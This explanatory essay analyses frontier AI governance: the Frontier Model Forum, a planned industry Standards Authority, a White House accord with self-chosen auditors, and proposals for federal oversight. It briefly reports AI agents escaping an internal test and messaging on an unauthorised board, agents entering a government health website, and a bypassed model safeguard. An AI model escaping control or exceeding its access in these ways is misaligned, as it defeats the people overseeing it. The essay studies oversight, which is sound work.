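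Employees can be a useful check on a lab without owning it. They could elect one or two directors and have a protected right to report a danger to the outside tester. German law goes further, giving employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 staff and half at those with more than 2,000. Two directors on a board of nine couldn't protect their colleagues' share prices by themselves, but they could make sure a warning reached the whole board.

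### What to ask a lab

Three questions may reveal more about who controls a lab than hours spent reading its charter. Who can stop a release? Who can dismiss that person? Has anybody tried? The answers below cover three labs as of late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive, the company's board or the Foundation's safety committee | The chief executive or the board | Mark Zuckerberg |
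| Who can dismiss them? | The board can dismiss the chief executive. The Foundation can replace the board and the committee. | The board can dismiss the chief executive. The trust can replace most of the board. | Nobody, without his own votes |
| Has anybody tried? | The old board dismissed Altman in 2023, and he was back in four days | There is no public case of the trust removing a director | Other shareholders have put proposals to annual meetings and lost |

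Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number others could check, and a stop that the lab had used or tested under independent observation. They would rather a lab admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its process. They also suggest counting decisions that changed after an objection, since a lab where objections work may seldom need a formal stop.

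Who controls a lab in practice may also depend on the immediate consequences of a decision. These include who would run the company if the chief executive left with half the staff, whether the supplier of its computers could cut it off, and how much the people voting on a delay would lose if the shares fell by a third.

A lab can test some of its control arrangements before a crisis. It could pick a model ready for release, have the person with the authority order a halt, and have an outside observer time how long the order takes to reach everyone who must obey it. The trustees or the Foundation could also call a practice meeting at a day's notice to see whether enough of them attend and whether they can reach a replacement director.

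## Judging the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write safety rules for labs that now mostly check themselves. The three companies already belong to a shared safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has no power to judge its members' models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The three labs and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a 501(c)(6) non-profit, a US tax category for business associations. An executive director leads it under a board of representatives from the member firms, whose fees fund it. The staff identify good safety practice, support research, and help firms, governments and academics share information about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Like INPO, the Forum doesn't lobby.

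The Forum's membership rules use a fairly loose definition of a frontier model. The model must beat every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous abilities. For example, if the best model that has been in wide use for a year scores 60 on a benchmark and the best model today scores 80, a lab whose model scores 65 meets the definition. The Forum chose a broad definition so that more firms could contribute, but Elon Musk's xAI had not joined by July 2026. TechCentral described it as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum.

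A board of members suits this work reasonably well, but it would be badly placed to decide whether a member's model is safe enough to release, which is the job Demis Hassabis wanted a new body to do.

### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could stop a release without a standards authority. The commerce secretary put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first limited its next model to partners the government had vetted.

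Hassabis published his plan in mid-July, while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up running Google's AI work in August, now chairs DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from and whether or not anyone could download it. Start-up and university models below the thresholds would be exempt.

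Labs would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. The labs would help design them at first, but the body would later write its own secret tests so that labs could not train their models to pass them. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

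The plan is vague about who would control the board. Hassabis's essay calls for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios, which interviewed him, reports that he envisages a majority of independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A board of eight lab executives, two professors and an open-source developer would fit the essay but not the interview. Even with an independent majority, the board's independence would depend on who chose those members, which neither account specifies.

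The review period is also uncertain. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model two days before launch would comply. Kahn describes the proposal as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger commitment. A charter would have to set a minimum.

Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If labs controlled the board, they would vote on whether to give up their own freedom to release models. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who leads research at the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start. But he said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, and he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

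The simplest roadmap would set a date for making the tests compulsory. A law could, for example, require them from January 1, 2028, unless Congress voted to wait. It would also have to specify which tests applied if the body had not finished its own by then, since the EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI because standards were late.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary stage would achieve much. He points out, according to TechCentral, that international standards bodies such as the Basel committee on banking worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. The American labs would not be entirely free to refuse, though, because after June a lab that skipped the review would have to worry that the government might freeze its model anyway. That possibility also weakens the proposal's promise of predictable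 rules, since Hassabis's body would leave the government's export-control powers in place.

### How the federal plan stalled

Sam Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly praised the proposal. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. According to Bloomberg, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that the SEC would oversee, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

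Stan writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the process stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved.

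That condition gave opponents something close to a veto, since Meta could prevent a consensus by refusing to join one. By late September, the three labs had reportedly chosen to start without the government rather than keep waiting.

### What is known about the Authority

The companies have confirmed little. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By early December, the three companies had not announced a launch, charter, board or list of members.

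The rest comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), a September 24 article based on people familiar with the plans. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same article, so they don't corroborate it. The article reports that the group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

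Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the Authority's reported tasks as supporting outside organisations that test models before release, writing guidelines for reporting incidents, defining what labs' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, and setting qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not agreed whether the Authority should also test models itself.

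These tasks could do some good even if the Authority never tests a model. Labs' safety frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider", and a shared definition would make a broken promise easier to spot. But if the labs write the definition, they could settle on the weakest promise that all three are willing to keep.

#### The people the labs have considered

The working group reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, for chief executive. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. The group had reportedly not formally approached everyone on its list.

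Leaders from both parties might help the Authority keep the public's trust after an election. The possible scientific advisers, however, have ties that could conflict with their role. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, so she could end up advising on the qualifications her own organisation would need. Paul Christiano advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Both know far more about testing than most candidates without such ties, which is a good reason to take their advice but doesn't justify letting them vote on matters that affect METR or OpenAI.

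The labs seem to be choosing leaders before settling the rules those leaders will work under. A chief executive hired this way would owe the job to three large companies, and might find it hard to insist on a charter the companies disliked.

#### Members and outsiders

The labs had not decided who could join. 李 reports that the labs did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, but that the Authority's benchmarks would determine which models needed evaluation later. A developer could therefore be subject to standards it had not helped write.

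Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, and a high threshold could help smaller firms by exempting them. But three labs that control the threshold could set it just below a competitor's next model, which is a good reason not to let them decide it. A body that three companies design in private also doesn't meet the standard OpenAI's own chief global affairs officer described in June, that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions with broad input (Fortune, 2026).

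#### Sanctions and antitrust law

Stan notes that the plans don't set out any enforcement powers. Antitrust law may limit what powers the labs could add. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement among labs to slow development could look like one. A statute that covers joint research gives only partial protection.

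American officials disagree with the labs' supporters about whether the labs need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern. He also mentioned a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies sharing information about cyber threats.

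That statement covers most of what the Frontier Model Forum does when it passes on warnings, but it doesn't clearly cover a decision by three labs that a fourth must delay its product. Without a government agency behind it, the Authority could probably publish standards and refuse to certify an auditor, but a joint order to hold back a model would carry serious legal risk. Its strongest sanction might be to announce that a lab had failed a test, which would matter only if customers, insurers or governments acted on it.

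### The federal testing centre

The American government already tests frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An executive order on June 2, 2026 also led to a voluntary federal review. Later that month, the White House was still pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In early August, officials went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The framework lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Labs therefore had a federal version of the voluntary review Hassabis described within weeks of his essay.

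Some members of the Authority's working group think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly. They have an interest in this argument, since a weak federal tester leaves more work for a private one. But CAISI does look fragile. Chris Fall resigned as its director in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic.

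A private tester could offer better salaries and probably recruit faster. But it would lack CAISI's access to classified knowledge about weapons, so it would need federal help to judge some of the gravest risks. If money is CAISI's main problem, the labs could instead ask Congress to impose a levy on them to pay for more federal testers. That would improve testing without letting the labs elect a board, though it wouldn't reduce turnover among CAISI's directors.

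### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

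The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company promises controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team that checks those controls. It also promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the process. The companies will meet to set standards. The accord leaves open whether a law should later require these steps.

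Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a lab's only control against biological risk were one easy test, an auditor who found that the lab had run it on every model and kept proper records could honestly report that the control was working, without considering whether the test was any good. The White House later described the auditors' job more broadly, as monitoring model safety, but the companies have not said which description their contracts will follow.

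#### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. It is to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and CNA (2026) reports that it will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

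The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because the companies must choose their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards have to exist. In that time, an auditor could tell a company that its draft standards are too weak, but the company could also find out which auditors would accept them.

#### Who chooses the auditors

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government appoints no common auditor and the accord sets no single testing method. Before 2002, the auditors of American companies worked under a similar arrangement, in which each audit firm picked the rival that would review it.

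An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays auditors. The state of Gujarat required factories to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to about half of several hundred plants and paid them from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

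The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from assigning the auditors. Rechecking a smoke reading is also far easier than rechecking a judgement about an AI model. But false reports were common in Gujarat even though pollution was easy to measure, and an auditor of AI models has more room to be lenient without anyone noticing.

#### Whether the accord changes anything

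AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* calls the accord an empty promise, because every signatory already had all four kinds of control. It also argues that the companies would gain if Congress turned the accord into law, since they would have written the rules and already met them. The first claim is probably too strong. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded gave internal auditors no role, so an internal team that checks the controls may be new at some companies. The second claim is a fair warning to legislators who might copy the accord without checking what it omits.

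The accord might have more force than its wording suggests. The FTC can act against companies that mislead the public, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might treat a broken promise to hire an auditor the same way. Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force, and AI Central reports that his commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their AI agents. The accord itself contains no penalties, so any penalty would have to come from the FTC or a court.

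### The rival designs

Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases, broadly because he thinks some models may be too dangerous to leave to a company's judgement. He would pattern it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Altman prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Axios describes his version as an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

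#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early version that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. That version would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

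The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of doing over $1 billion of damage or of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

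Under Anthropic's bill, a model would go on sale when the evidence about it was unclear unless the government could persuade a judge to stop it, whereas an aircraft stays on the ground until its manufacturer supplies clearer evidence. Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, since the Commerce Department froze its models overnight in June. But a bill could protect labs from arbitrary orders and still make them prove that a model had passed its tests before release, with a quick appeal if the agency refused.

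California and Illinois have chosen, in different ways, to register evaluators by law. This approach lets several organisations compete to develop better tests, and the government can withdraw a bad evaluator's registration. But if labs choose their own evaluators, the evaluators may compete to be lenient. The law would need to specify who assigns an evaluator to each lab.

#### Evaluators inside the labs

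A review just before release can miss accidents during development. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. Holland & Knight count about 1,200 agents that escaped during the test, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

Amodei's September essay, which called on the industry to slow down, proposed to address this problem with evaluators who work inside the labs. Organisations such as METR would get continuing, employee-like access to a lab's systems, training and safety work. An evaluator inside the lab might have noticed the July agents, whereas Hassabis's 30-day review would have begun too late. The evaluators would still need someone outside the lab to report to, and a right to keep their access after reporting, because a lab that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw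 it.

#### Company responsibility

Meta wants each company to be responsible for its own products, with no shared public or private overseer, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The accord fits this view because each company keeps its own controls and hires its own auditor. Zuckerberg signed it and called it a significant step.

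Company responsibility prevents a single body's mistake from spreading to every lab, and it prevents a group of labs from using the rules to keep others out. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, has argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. Those laws work best after the harm, when somebody can identify the product that caused it and the company can pay. If a model helped to start an epidemic, investigators might not be able to trace the harm to it, and the company might not be able to pay for the damage.

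#### Governments outside the United States

Most of these designs would let American institutions make decisions that affect everyone else. TechCentral observes that Hassabis's proposal gives no say to African governments or other countries that use frontier models but don't build them. The proposal also doesn't explain how an American body could compel Chinese developers to submit their models.

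In November 2026 the Australian government announced a plan for mandatory safety standards and a new regulator, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The same day, the government published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. It has not yet published the bill, a starting date or the thresholds that would decide which companies the bill covers.

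### Who would hold each power

The table compares the Forum, the planned Authority, the accord and an agency like the one Amodei describes. "Unknown" means the arrangement's planners have not made the answer public and may not have decided.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Authority | White House accord | FAA-style agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the founding rules | The founding labs | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported | The White House and six companies | Congress |
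| Appoint and remove the board | Member firms supply its members | Unknown. The labs are reportedly choosing the first leaders. | Each company chooses its own board committee | Probably the president, with the Senate's approval |
| Supply the money | Member firms, through fees | Unknown, but probably the labs | Each company pays for its own controls and auditor | Unknown. Taxes or a levy could pay for it. |
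| Change the rules later | Probably the member firms | Unknown | The companies and the White House | Congress, with the agency writing the detailed rules |
| Sanctions | None over a member's models | Unknown | None | Blocking a release |
| Who speaks for the public | Nobody | Unknown. No report mentions a public seat. | Nobody directly, though officials follow progress | Elected officials, for Americans only |

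Five of the six unknown or partly unknown cells belong to the Authority, so any verdict on it is provisional. The next few months are also the easiest time to influence it, because the founders can still change the draft charter without anybody giving up a seat. After the launch, every improvement will need the consent of people who already hold power. The founders could publish the draft and invite comments before they elect a board.

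The Forum needs the least change. Its most useful reform would be to require members to send CAISI copies of serious warnings, at least when a model has broken into somebody else's systems. INPO similarly promised to tell its regulator about unreported violations. Some labs might share less under such a rule, so it should exclude near misses that stayed inside a lab. An outsider would then know whether members were still sharing warnings, which only the members can tell now.

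The best single change to the Authority would be to let an outside institution, such as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, appoint most of its board. The charter should require that institution's consent to any change in the arrangement. This reform should come before stronger sanctions, because three labs with the power to punish others would worry competitors and antitrust officials. An independent majority could publish embarrassing results from the start and would be safer to trust with sanctions later. The labs can make this change without waiting for Congress or the White House. If they refuse, legislators will have good evidence of how independent the Authority is likely to be.

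The accord would gain most from having someone other than the audited company choose the auditor. CAISI could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each company, with payment from a common fund. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models well, so the list would be short at first, and an evaluator with close ties to a lab could not audit that lab. Even with a short list, assignment by CAISI would stop companies from choosing the most agreeable auditor.

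A federal agency would have the strongest sanction and the most exposure to politics. A president who can dismiss its head could press it to hold back a critic's model or approve a friend's too easily. The most valuable safeguard would be requiring the agency to publish its test results and reasons with every decision, except for details that would help an attacker, and to defend them in court within days if a lab appealed. Congress should also let independent experts challenge approvals, because a lab has no reason to appeal when its own model is approved too easily.
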